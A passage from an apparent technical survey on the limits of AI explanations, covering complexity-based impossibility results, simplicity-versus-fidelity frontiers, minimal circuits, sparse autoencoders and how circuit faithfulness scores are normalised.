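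Rao's proof goes wrong in its special case for zero-probability inputs. It assumes that adding corrections for these inputs to the simpler function would give a description of f shorter than the shortest possible one. But the corrections also add length, possibly as much as the simplification saved. Three facts are too few for Kolmogorov complexity to mean much, but the same problem arises at any scale. A model could follow the two-condition rule on every application that ever arrives and an enormous random table on all the others. Its complexity would be huge, but the two-condition rule would still have an average error of zero.

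### How many errors a short explanation has to make

Rao uses random functions to show that errors can be common as well as unavoidable. The proof considers a model with n yes-or-no inputs, where a coin flip decides the model's answer to each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Rao proves that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to roughly 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations.

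A crude method needs fewer bits than this supposed limit. With n = 10, the model has 1,024 answers. The method lists 614 of them and uses one more bit to record which answer is more common among the other 410. This takes 615 bits plus a short program to read the list, compared with a limit of about 1,014 bits. It is right on at least 614 + 205 = 819 inputs, or about 80%. The same proportions work for any larger n, so the theorem is false as stated.

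The mistake is in a step called a union bound, which adds up each possible explanation's chance of succeeding by luck. For a single explanation, Rao bounds the chance of matching three-quarters of a random table at about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ). There are nearly 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or fewer, so the total is small only if k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ. Rao lets k rise almost to 2ⁿ, where the total is far above 1 and therefore places no limit on the probability.

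The correct trade-off comes from rate-distortion theory, the study of how short a description can be if it may contain errors. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, supply the two facts it needs. Let ε be the share of answers that the explanation gets wrong, up to one half, and let H be the binary entropy:

H(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε))

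First, any one explanation is within error ε of at most 2^(2ⁿ × H(ε)) tables. There are 2^(2ⁿ) tables altogether, so dividing gives the smallest number of explanations that could cover them all, and most tables need an explanation of at least about

2ⁿ × (1 − H(ε)) bits.

Second, a set of explanations not much larger than this minimum is enough to cover every table, so the figure is roughly attainable as well as necessary. For the table of 1,024 coin flips, it works out as follows:

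| Answers matched | Length of explanation |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 0 bits |
| 75% | about 193 bits |
| 90% | about 544 bits |
| 99% | about 941 bits |
| 100% | about 1,024 bits |

Errors fall gradually as the explanation grows, and each further percentage point of fidelity takes more bits than the one before. A percentage point takes about 8 bits between 50% and 75% fidelity, and the last one takes about 83.

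A random table is also the hardest case, because nobody could predict its missing entries from the others. People use trained models, by contrast, because the models do well on new cases. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions in some regions of their inputs, but gives no evidence of this.

Rao also shows that for smooth models, whose outputs change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the size of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The construction divides the input space into small cubes and lists one output for each. If every variable lies between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, two variables require 64 cubes and ten require about 1.1 trillion.

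This proves that a list of that length is enough, but not that it is necessary. A risk score that averages ten inputs is smooth, and one line explains it exactly. Rao also gives a lower bound meant to confirm the exponential growth, but with the numbers above it requires only about 33 bits for ten inputs, and it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Some smooth functions do need enormously long explanations, such as one with an unpredictable bump or dip in every cube. The theorem can't establish whether a particular trained model resembles that function or the average.

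### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang, in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, brought in the difficulty of the model's task. Their theorem covers models with random outputs, including language models. They count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. For every input x and output y, they prove that

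−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. Its negative logarithm is the model's log-loss, which is small when the model gives the right output a high probability. The symbol ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behavior on x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

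The proof uses the explanation to compress y. The explanation is enough to calculate the model's probabilities, so a standard code that gives shorter labels to more likely outputs can identify y in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the label together form a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

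Suzuki and Wang average this over the environment and call the result a quadrilemma. An AI system and its explanation can't combine a complex environment, good performance, complete faithfulness and an explanation short enough to interpret. The inequality is sound, but its strength depends on how much of C(y|x) remains after subtracting the log-loss, which can vary, as two extreme environments show.

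| What the model has to output | Complexity | Lowest possible log-loss | Left for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new coin flips each time | about 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | about 0 bits |
| The same patternless 1,000-bit password each time | about 1,000 bits | 0 bits | about 1,000 bits |

Both environments are equally complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. In the first, "every bit is a fair coin flip" is a complete and very short explanation of the best possible model. The quadrilemma holds here only because this model counts as a poor performer, although no model could do better. In the second, a complete explanation has to contain the password.

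Natural environments lie in between. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, the expected complexity of an output roughly equals the entropy of its source, which measures how unpredictable the source is. The approximation is good when the source's probabilities have a short description. No model's average log-loss can be lower than the entropy, so the average amount left for the explanation is at most about the length of a description of the environment's own probabilities, and it can be zero.

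Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length if entropy replaces complexity. They respond by proving that the gap between entropy and complexity can be arbitrarily large, using a source that always emits one complicated string. Grünwald and Vitányi make the same point with a source that has only two possible messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, but both messages can be arbitrarily complex. These examples show that the bound can be large, but not that it is large for language.

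There is also a ceiling on the bound for any single prompt. A program can always produce y by simply containing it, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. For a model that only approves or refuses, the inequality therefore requires at most about one bit of explanation, which is no constraint at all. For a chatbot's answer, it can never require an explanation much longer than the answer. (Suzuki and Wang note that their framework can treat the model's internal values as part of its output, which would raise the ceiling.)

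The same proof limits global explanations more seriously when applied to many prompts at once. Suppose a language model can correctly recall a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers. A complete explanation of the model would let someone reconstruct all of them, so it must contain about 33 million bits. The phone numbers have 10 million digits in total, while Suzuki and Wang give the record for memorizing digits of pi as 70,000. Knowledge of arbitrary facts is therefore a good reason to think no complete explanation of a large language model could be short. It is better evidence than the complexity of text in general, because much of that complexity may be unpredictability that no model captures.

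Suzuki and Wang admit that probably nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program can generate good text, and their evidence is that nothing before large models did it well.

### Explanations that are exact and still shorter than the network

Both papers compare explanations with the shortest possible description of something, rather than with the network as stored. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation, but one far too long to read. At four bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters is 28 billion bits long. They estimate that someone reading around the clock would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the model would take about seven years to read. But this is only one complete explanation, and others may be shorter. For example, if two neurons always compute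 the same value, one can replace the other. The small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand had an exact explanation with only a few variables.

A short description may also be useless to a reader. If a chess program learned entirely by playing against itself, and its training is repeatable, then the rules of chess, the training code and the starting random seed determine all its weights. That description might fit in a few thousand lines, even if the program has billions of weights. It would be completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because a computer could use it to rerun the training and calculate any output. But it wouldn't help anyone see why the program gave up a bishop. For this program, the gap theorem can rule out exact explanations only if they are shorter than that description.

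Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and they note that their theory ignores computing time. Rao formally defines an interpretable function as one with low enough Kolmogorov complexity, a definition that would include the chess program's training code.

Limiting the explanation to some of the inputs can also make it both short and exact. "For applicants without a guarantor, the model approves if income is high and debt is low" has no exceptions. Rao proves that the best local explanations of a given size have, on average, a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global one, since the global explanation can be reused locally.

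Rao also makes the stronger claim that, for smooth models, the size of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the region and δ is the allowed error. The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes so little within the region that one number describes it. For larger regions, Rao divides the space into small pieces and describes a program that finds the right piece and returns its value. The calculation counts the instructions for finding the piece but leaves out the stored values. With ten inputs, L = 1, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, there would be on the order of 10 million of these values. The size of a local explanation can therefore grow as that of a global one does, unless the region is very small or the model is simple there.

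Another of Rao's results is more encouraging. If a smooth model takes 1,000 inputs but the data it is used on lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the size of an explanation that is accurate on average depends on the 10 dimensions, not the 1,000 inputs. As in the loan population without guarantors, inputs that never occur don't have to make the explanation longer.

### Leaving things out without getting anything wrong

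Rao defines an explanation as a function with an output for every input, and Suzuki and Wang require it to determine the probability of every output. Neither definition allows an explanation to leave some cases open. Yet both of these statements about the loan model are true: "Everyone with a guarantor gets approval" and "Everyone with a low income and no guarantor gets a refusal". They use only two of the three facts, and no two-fact rule can match the model on all eight combinations. But they cover only six of the combinations and leave open what happens to people with a high income and no guarantor.

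Avoiding errors means covering fewer cases. The two statements cover 400 of the lender's 1,000 applications and get none wrong. The rule "approve if income is high or there is a guarantor" uses the same two facts and covers all 1,000, but gets 40 wrong. An explanation that covers nothing is never wrong, so a partial explanation is worth having only if it covers the cases that someone cares about.

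For the random table, an explanation needs a full bit for each answer it settles with certainty, because the rest of the table gives no clue to that answer. So 512 bits can provide half of the 1,024 answers with no errors, or all of them with about 89% right. Guessing the half missing from the first explanation would bring its fidelity to only about 75%. But a user of the second explanation can't tell which 11% of the answers are wrong, and that was Rudin's objection to the surrogate with 90% fidelity.

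Partial explanations also avoid the problem posed by the phone numbers. "The model learned these numbers from a directory in its training data" could be true, short and useful, even though nobody could reconstruct a single number from it. By contrast, in Rudin's example, a surrogate attributes a prediction to race when the model doesn't use race. That explanation is false, even as a partial one.

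A partial explanation also has to make clear which cases it covers. Otherwise an applicant who learns that a guarantor secures approval might conclude that nothing else does.

### What the two papers conclude about regulation

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume the faithfulness of explanations is "always incomplete", and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. This is reasonable advice for large language models. But they write that explanations will "continue to be unfaithful", which doesn't follow if "unfaithful" means false, because their theorem concerns only complete explanations. They leave limits on partial explanations to future work.

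They allow an exception where people can accept a surrogate in place of the original model. Complete faithfulness may then be possible, with some loss of performance. This is close to Rudin's remedy of using a readable model from the start, though she disputes that this reduces performance on tabular data.

Rao goes further and argues that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can follow.

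The proof fails to show that the error exceeds any negligible level once a model is complex enough, because the bound it relies on is the smallest distance between two outputs, which doesn't grow with the model's complexity. It shows only that the error is nonzero on at least one input. A system can also be capable without being complex. A short program can multiply thousand-digit numbers far faster than any person, and its code explains it exactly.

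Rao's practical recommendations hold up better than the trilemma. Rao recommends that regulators state both the largest acceptable explanation and the largest acceptable error, set stricter limits for riskier uses, tailor the limits to the purpose of the explanation, and check in advance that a requirement is achievable. Finding one explanation that meets the limits proves that the requirement is achievable. Proving that a requirement is unachievable is much harder, because nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. A regulator could prove it for a restricted form of explanation, such as trees with at most three questions, if the model has few enough possible inputs to test every one.

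Rao cites Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency" for users of high-risk systems to interpret their output, as an example of a possible contradiction. The theorems would conflict with a requirement for a short explanation that is complete and exact for every model, but "sufficient transparency" is a weaker requirement. The US rule on credit refusals is also weaker, since a lender has to give only the principal reasons. None of these impossibility results prevents those reasons from being true.

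## Measuring simplicity and what it costs in fidelity

If a short explanation has to leave something out, it helps to know how much fidelity each extra piece would add. We can find out by comparing explanations of every size and keeping those on the Pareto frontier. An explanation is on the frontier if no other improves on its simplicity or fidelity without being worse on the other measure.

For the loan model, a rule's size is the number of conditions it has, and its fidelity is the share of the lender's 1,000 applicants for whom the rule and the model give the same output.

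| Conditions | Best rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve everyone | 60% |
| 1 | Approve if income is high | 92% |
| 2 | Approve if income is high and debt is low | 96% |
| 2 | Approve if income is high or there is a guarantor | 96% |
| 3 | The loan model's own rule | 100% |

The two rules with two conditions tie, but they are wrong about different applicants. "Income is high and debt is low" wrongly predicts a refusal for the 40 applicants with a guarantor. "Income is high or there is a guarantor" wrongly predicts an approval for the 40 applicants with high income and high debt. The frontier gives no reason to prefer either rule, but a borrower with high income and high debt needs the one that mentions debt, while a borrower with a guarantor needs the one that mentions guarantors.

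The model's real rule also ties at 100% with the rule that misuses debt ("approve if debt is low and the applicant has either a high income or a guarantor"), because both have three conditions. A frontier based on fidelity therefore doesn't distinguish them.

The frontier also depends on who applies. If all eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor were equally common, "approve if there is a guarantor" would agree with the model on seven of them, or 87.5%. No rule with two conditions does better, so two-condition rules would no longer be on the frontier.

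### Counting the parts

Most measures of simplicity are counts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (*Unifying VXAI*, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose automatic ways to evaluate explanations, and 51 of them measure the explanation's size. For an attribution or a linear surrogate, the usual count is the number of features with a non-zero score, as in LIME's complexity penalty. For rules, Subhash and colleagues list the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest rule and the total number of conditions. The loan model has two approval rules ("high income and low debt" and "has a guarantor"), with two conditions in the longest rule and three in total.

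We can measure a decision tree's simplicity by its depth, which is the most questions anyone has to answer, or by the total number of questions in it. Two trees reproduce the loan model exactly. In the first, applicants answer questions about a guarantor, then income, then debt, and stop as soon as the decision is settled. In the second, they start with income. Applicants with low incomes then answer a question about a guarantor. Those with high incomes answer one about debt and, if their debt is high, one about a guarantor.

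| | Guarantor first | Income first |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 | 3 |
| Questions in the tree | 3 | 4 |
| Average questions per applicant | 2.56 | 2.04 |

The guarantor-first tree is smaller, but the income-first tree is quicker to use, because few applicants have a guarantor and using the smaller tree means checking every applicant for one. Someone who has to remember the whole policy would find the guarantor-first tree simpler, while a clerk who processes applications one at a time would prefer the income-first tree.

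### Entropy and effective complexity

Attributions often give many features tiny scores, and a plain count treats these like the large ones. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, propose measuring how widely an attribution spreads its weight. If aᵢ is the score of feature i, they calculate each feature's share of the total and take the entropy of the shares:

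pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The result ranges from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to ln d, when d features share the weight equally. The simplified LIME scores for an approved applicant were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.04 in a narrow neighborhood, which gives about 0.8. In a wider neighborhood they were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.47, which gives about 1.1, almost the maximum for three features.

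Entropy and feature counts can rank the same explanations in opposite orders of simplicity. Suppose one attribution splits its weight 90%, 5% and 5% among three features, and another splits it equally between two. The equal split is simpler by feature count, but it has the higher entropy, 0.69 compared with 0.39. Entropy is the better measure if readers can ignore the small scores, but a lender that has to report every factor should count features.

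Bhatt and colleagues also show that averaging explanations can make them more complex. If one method gives all the weight to one feature and a second method gives it all to another, each explanation has an entropy of 0. Their average splits the weight equally, so its entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two features.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes a measure called effective complexity. It ranks the features by the size of their scores, holds the top k at their actual values and lets the others vary. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which the expected error is below a chosen tolerance.

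Suppose an attribution for an applicant in the main approved group ranks income first and debt second. If income is held fixed while the other features vary as they do among the lender's applicants, the decision changes 6.7% of the time. It never changes if debt is held fixed too. The effective complexity is therefore 1 with a tolerance of 10% and 2 with a tolerance of 5%. If the attribution had ranked debt first, the decision would have changed 23.1% of the time with only debt fixed, so the effective complexity would have been 2 even with the 10% tolerance. Because a bad ranking makes an explanation look more complex, this measure is partly a test of faithfulness, and plotting it against fidelity would count some of the same errors twice.

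### Description length

Counts of rules, questions and features can't be compared with one another, but we can convert them all into bits, which also puts size and errors on the same scale. Suppose someone knows the income, debt and guarantor status of all 1,000 applicants and needs to learn the model's decisions. We could send them a rule and a list of the applicants it gets wrong. Listing the exceptions takes about 970 bits for "approve everyone", 400 bits for the best rule with one condition, 240 bits for either of the best rules with two conditions and none for the full rule. The rules themselves add little to the message, because a table of all eight combinations takes only 8 bits. The full rule therefore gives by far the shortest message.

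The answer depends on the number of decisions. With only 25 applicants in the same proportions, a rule with two conditions would make one mistake, and identifying that applicant takes less than 5 bits, so a third condition might not be worth adding. Description length also ignores how hard a message is to read, as the earlier example of the chess program's training code showed.

### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

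Researchers usually measure a circuit's size by counting its components or connections, and they often look for a "minimal" circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using a network with six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines its nodes by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

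| Nodes | What each computes |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Identical nodes cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if its nodes also combine to give x₂ on every input.

- A faithful circuit is **quasi-minimal** if it contains at least one node whose removal would break it. The whole network qualifies because of v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
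- It is **locally minimal** if removing any single node would break it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful.
- It is **subset-minimal** if removing any group of nodes would break it. The circuit {v₂, v₄} qualifies, since neither node gives x₂ by itself.
- It is **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer nodes. Only {v₁} qualifies.

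Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes to illustrate quasi-minimality, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five makes it unfaithful. The standard search starts with the whole network and drops each component that it can remove without losing faithfulness. In this network, it drops v₆ and then stops at those five nodes, whatever order it uses. A researcher could truthfully report that the circuit fails if any one node is removed, although a single node would have been enough.

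The search gets stuck because adding a node can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as happens when v₂ is added to {v₁}. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. They prove that with such a test, a single sweep through the components always finds a subset-minimal circuit.

Blocking sets help in the search for the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. With a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower limit on the circuit's size. In experiments on image classifiers, the standard search sometimes found circuits of exactly this size, which proves that they were as small as possible.

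Circuits that meet a stronger standard of minimality take longer to find. In a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of 10 tests of faithfulness, a single pass through the components takes 1,000, and guaranteeing a locally minimal circuit can take about a million. In the experiments, the quickest search found larger circuits, and the slowest came closest to the smallest possible size.

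### Whether smaller explanations are easier to understand

The best support for these measures comes from studies of rules. Subhash and colleagues report that, in user studies, the mental effort of working through an explanation often significantly affects its usefulness. A 2018 study they cite, by Narayanan and colleagues, described sets of rules by the number of lines, terms in each explanation, repeated terms and "cognitive chunks", or distinct concepts. Counting chunks takes into account that a familiar concept requires little effort the second time.

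The evidence for the other measures is weaker. Subhash and colleagues note that entropy is easy to compute but may not match how people think about complexity. Hadad and colleagues say it is a common convention to treat smaller circuits as easier to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that automatic simplicity scores are useful substitutes when human studies are too expensive, but can't establish that an explanation helps anyone. A frontier with circuit size on one axis therefore shows how much fidelity is lost by making a circuit smaller, which may differ from how much is lost by making it understandable.

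### Frontiers measured on trained models

Short explanations of single decisions can be very accurate. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested their probabilistic sufficient explanations on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s in 784-pixel images. Across 50 test images, fixing 10 well-chosen pixels preserved the model's decision with an average probability of about 99%, and fixing 20 raised this to almost 100%.

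Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Anchors, an earlier method that looks for features sufficient to preserve a decision. Anchors' explanations achieved only 66% against a target of 95%. Wang and colleagues' explanations of the same size achieved 86%, so Anchors' were well below the frontier. A low score for a short explanation may mean only that the method chose the wrong features.

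Their other experiment used Adult, a census dataset with 11 features after they removed three.

| Features held fixed | Average probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 4.3 on average | 100%, guaranteed |

Allowing a 5% chance of a different decision roughly halved the length of the explanation. With one feature, though, the standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so one feature was nearly enough for some people and far from enough for others.

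Global surrogates can lose fidelity as they use more features. Curves in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) show this for classifiers that can give each item several labels, such as the moods of a piece of music. White measured fidelity with AUC, which here scores how well the surrogate's ranking of items matches the classifier's labels. On a music dataset called Emotions, the AUC of decision trees fell from 0.858 with about three features per label to 0.764 with about 20. On a dataset of yeast genes, it fell from 0.828 with about six features to 0.741 with about 50.

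The trees beyond the peak were less faithful because they had overfitted, which means they had learned accidental patterns in the data used to build them, and those patterns didn't hold for new data. These trees are all off the frontier, since a smaller one is more faithful. But longer explanations don't have to be less faithful, because a larger tree can always give the same answers as a smaller one.

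White's own surrogate, FLEX, improved steadily as it used more features and reached 0.969 on Emotions. But White scored FLEX on the data used to fit it and the trees on new data, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison therefore favors FLEX, and the steady improvement doesn't show that adding features would help on new inputs.

The choice of fidelity measure also matters. When FLEX imitated a random forest (a model that combines many trees) on a dataset of scenes, its AUC was 0.984 but its precision was only 0.553. FLEX ranked the images almost exactly as the forest did, but about 45% of the labels it assigned were ones the forest had not assigned.

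### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a weighted sum of a few active features, chosen from a large dictionary that it learns. The fewer features it may use, the less accurate the copy. Researchers usually plot this trade with the average number of active features per token, called L0, on one axis. The other axis is either the reconstruction error or a score called loss recovered:

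(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's loss when it runs normally, H* is its loss when the autoencoder's copy replaces the real activity, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace that activity. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12. The score, (H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H), is then 8.7/9, or 97%. It is this high even though the copy raises the loss by 10%, because zeros raise the loss far more.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs by training over 200 autoencoders on two small language models. The Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the standard curve, but it was the best on five of the eight measures in the typical range of 40 to 200 active features. One of these measures is whether researchers can change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing a related one, such as the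 language people speak there. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good curve is "necessary but not sufficient".

They also describe how the pressure to use few features can distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can use one fewer feature for pigs by activating only "pig" and not "mammal". The "mammal" feature then means "mammal, except pigs". Someone who labeled it "mammal" after looking at a few examples would be wrong about pigs and have no warning.

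Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong explanation can score better on the curve than a right one. They created artificial activity from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five at a time. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with exactly the right 50 features and the same limit.

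The correct autoencoder does worse because it has to leave out most of the active features. The trained one does better by mixing features that tend to occur together, so each feature it uses also includes a little of the others. It also adds to each feature negative amounts of features that rarely occur with it. In a language model, for example, a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative trace of Harry Potter. When L0 was set to its true value of 11, the trained autoencoder recovered the correct features.

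This gives a reason to prefer one point on the curve. Mixed features overlap more, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap as the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions. In the artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen by this method matched the one that performed best at detecting known concepts from a few features. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too low an L0. The argument depends on a model's activity being a sum of separate features, which was true of the artificial data by design but is only a hypothesis about language models.

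Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, which makes it hard to check these scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features to test six of the scores from *SAEBench*. A good score should be higher for autoencoders whose features are closer to the known ones.

Recent work also counts the size of the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) plotted loss recovered and reconstruction error against the number of active features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A standard dictionary for this model has 4,096 features of 512 numbers each, about 2.1 million in all. The expander design limits each feature to a few fixed positions. With 16 positions per feature, the dictionary would need about 65,000 numbers. This saves storage, but a reader still has as many active features to interpret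 in the explanation of one token.

### Choosing a point on the curve

One can set a minimum fidelity and take the simplest explanation that meets it, or set a maximum size and take the most faithful explanation that fits. Wang and colleagues limited the size because they found it easier to decide how many features people should read than how high the expected score should be. A fidelity requirement is safer when mistakes have serious consequences, since a size limit doesn't guarantee accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few published scores come with a clear threshold for a good explanation, so these scores are little help in setting either limit.

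A third approach sets a minimum number of errors that a condition must remove to be worth adding. For the loan model, the first condition removes 320 errors, and the second and third remove 40 each. If the minimum is 50, we should stop at "approve if income is high". If it is 30, we should use the full rule. The rules with two conditions are on the frontier, but they are never the only best choice, whatever minimum we set.

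All these approaches treat errors as equal unless the fidelity measure gives some of them more weight. If wrongly discouraging someone with a guarantor is worse than wrongly encouraging someone with heavy debts, the lender can count the first mistake double. "Income is high or there is a guarantor" then scores higher than "income is high and debt is low", with which it was previously tied.

### When a better vocabulary removes the trade

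A frontier shows the best explanations available in one vocabulary, so adding a word can shift the whole frontier. Suppose we call an applicant "creditworthy" if they have a high income and low debt. "Approve if creditworthy" has one condition and agrees with the loan model on 96% of applicants, compared with 92% for the best single condition without the new word. "Approve if creditworthy or there is a guarantor" has two conditions and agrees with the model on every applicant. These explanations are shorter and more accurate for a loan officer who already uses the word, but an applicant who has to learn the definition still has three conditions to understand (high income, low debt and a guarantor).

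Something similar happened in Genbase, one of White's datasets, where the classifiers assign proteins to functional classes. Biologists had already put the useful concepts into the data, since the features record whether a protein contains certain motifs, which are short patterns associated with particular functions. A tree with one feature per label reached an AUC of at least 0.993, so a longer explanation could add almost no fidelity.

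Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare the features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar, and test them separately. Their model was a decision tree that used 10 measurements of the writing to identify which of 12 copyists had written a passage of the Avila Bible, a 12th-century manuscript. They used LIME to explain one of the tree's predictions with three versions of the measurements. The table gives the mutual information, which is how much one can learn about another variable from the features, and R², which is how well LIME's surrogate fitted the tree.

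| Features | Information about the original measurements | Information about the tree's predictions | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Ranges, such as "0.33 to 0.71" | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Three random measurements overwritten | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Replacing exact measurements with ranges discarded most of the detail but kept most of the information the tree used. The fit was slightly worse, so this simplification did reduce fidelity. Overwriting three measurements with a meaningless value gave the highest R², but LIME's explanation then presented some evidence for the prediction as evidence against it, or the reverse. Although the ranges had the lowest R², they gave an explanation closer to the tree's real rules.

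A new vocabulary can also make an explanation look simpler than it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could copy a model's activity perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible state. Similarly, the rule "approve if the application is on the approved list" has one condition and is always right about the loan model. All the complexity has moved into the dictionary or the list, so a fair measure of size has to include any part of the vocabulary that the reader doesn't already know.

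## Whether different faithfulness scores can be compared

A minimum fidelity is useful only if the same number means the same thing from one study to the next. For circuits it usually doesn't. The usual score compares a circuit's success at a task with the full model's:

score = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses this form because it gives 0 and 1 a meaning. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit (the network with everything ablated) and 1 if it does as well as the full model.

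Suppose the loan model is again a two-component network, and someone proposes the component for "high income and low debt" as the circuit, leaving out the one for the guarantor. Success is the share of the lender's 1,000 applicants who get the full model's decision. The score depends on what replaces the ablated activity:

| Replacement | Empty circuit | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 40% | 96% | 0.93 |
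| Values from a random applicant | 52% | 94.6% | 0.89 |
| Values from an applicant with a guarantor | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If the replacement values are zeros, the empty circuit refuses everyone, which is right for 400 applicants. The circuit is wrong only about the 40 with a guarantor, so its score is (96 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.93. If the replacement values come from an applicant who has a guarantor, the network approves everyone whether or not it keeps the circuit, so the score is 0. This score is correct, because income and debt don't affect the decision once there is a guarantor. But someone who saw only the two scores would think they came from different circuits.

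### Scores of 3.48 and 0.07

Agreement can't exceed 100%, so the loan circuit can't score above 1. Most studies of language models instead measure success by the margin between two possible answers, which has no upper limit.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences with ambiguous beginnings, such as "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was too long". They built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and scored them on the margin between continuations that fit one reading and continuations that fit the other.

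| Model | Example | Features in circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

The smallest circuit's score of 3.48, read as a percentage, means that it is 348% faithful. It is unclear whether this score is worse than 0.07, because 3.48 is further from 1 but is too large by a factor of about 3.5, while 0.07 is too small by a factor of about 14.

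Hanna and Mueller think the circuit that scored 3.48 lacks many features that favor the opposite reading. The score slowly approached 1 as they added features, but this is weak support for their explanation, since any circuit must reach 1 once it includes the whole model. The scores for the two models also come from slightly different tests. Every circuit automatically included the features in the earliest layers, because these mostly detect particular words, and Gemma's circuits included more layers this way than Pythia's.

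### Averages that exaggerate or hide errors

Hanna and Mueller calculated a ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios. Other researchers average the margins first and calculate one ratio at the end. The two methods can give very different answers from the same runs. In this example, the empty circuit's margin is always 0:

| | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
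| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

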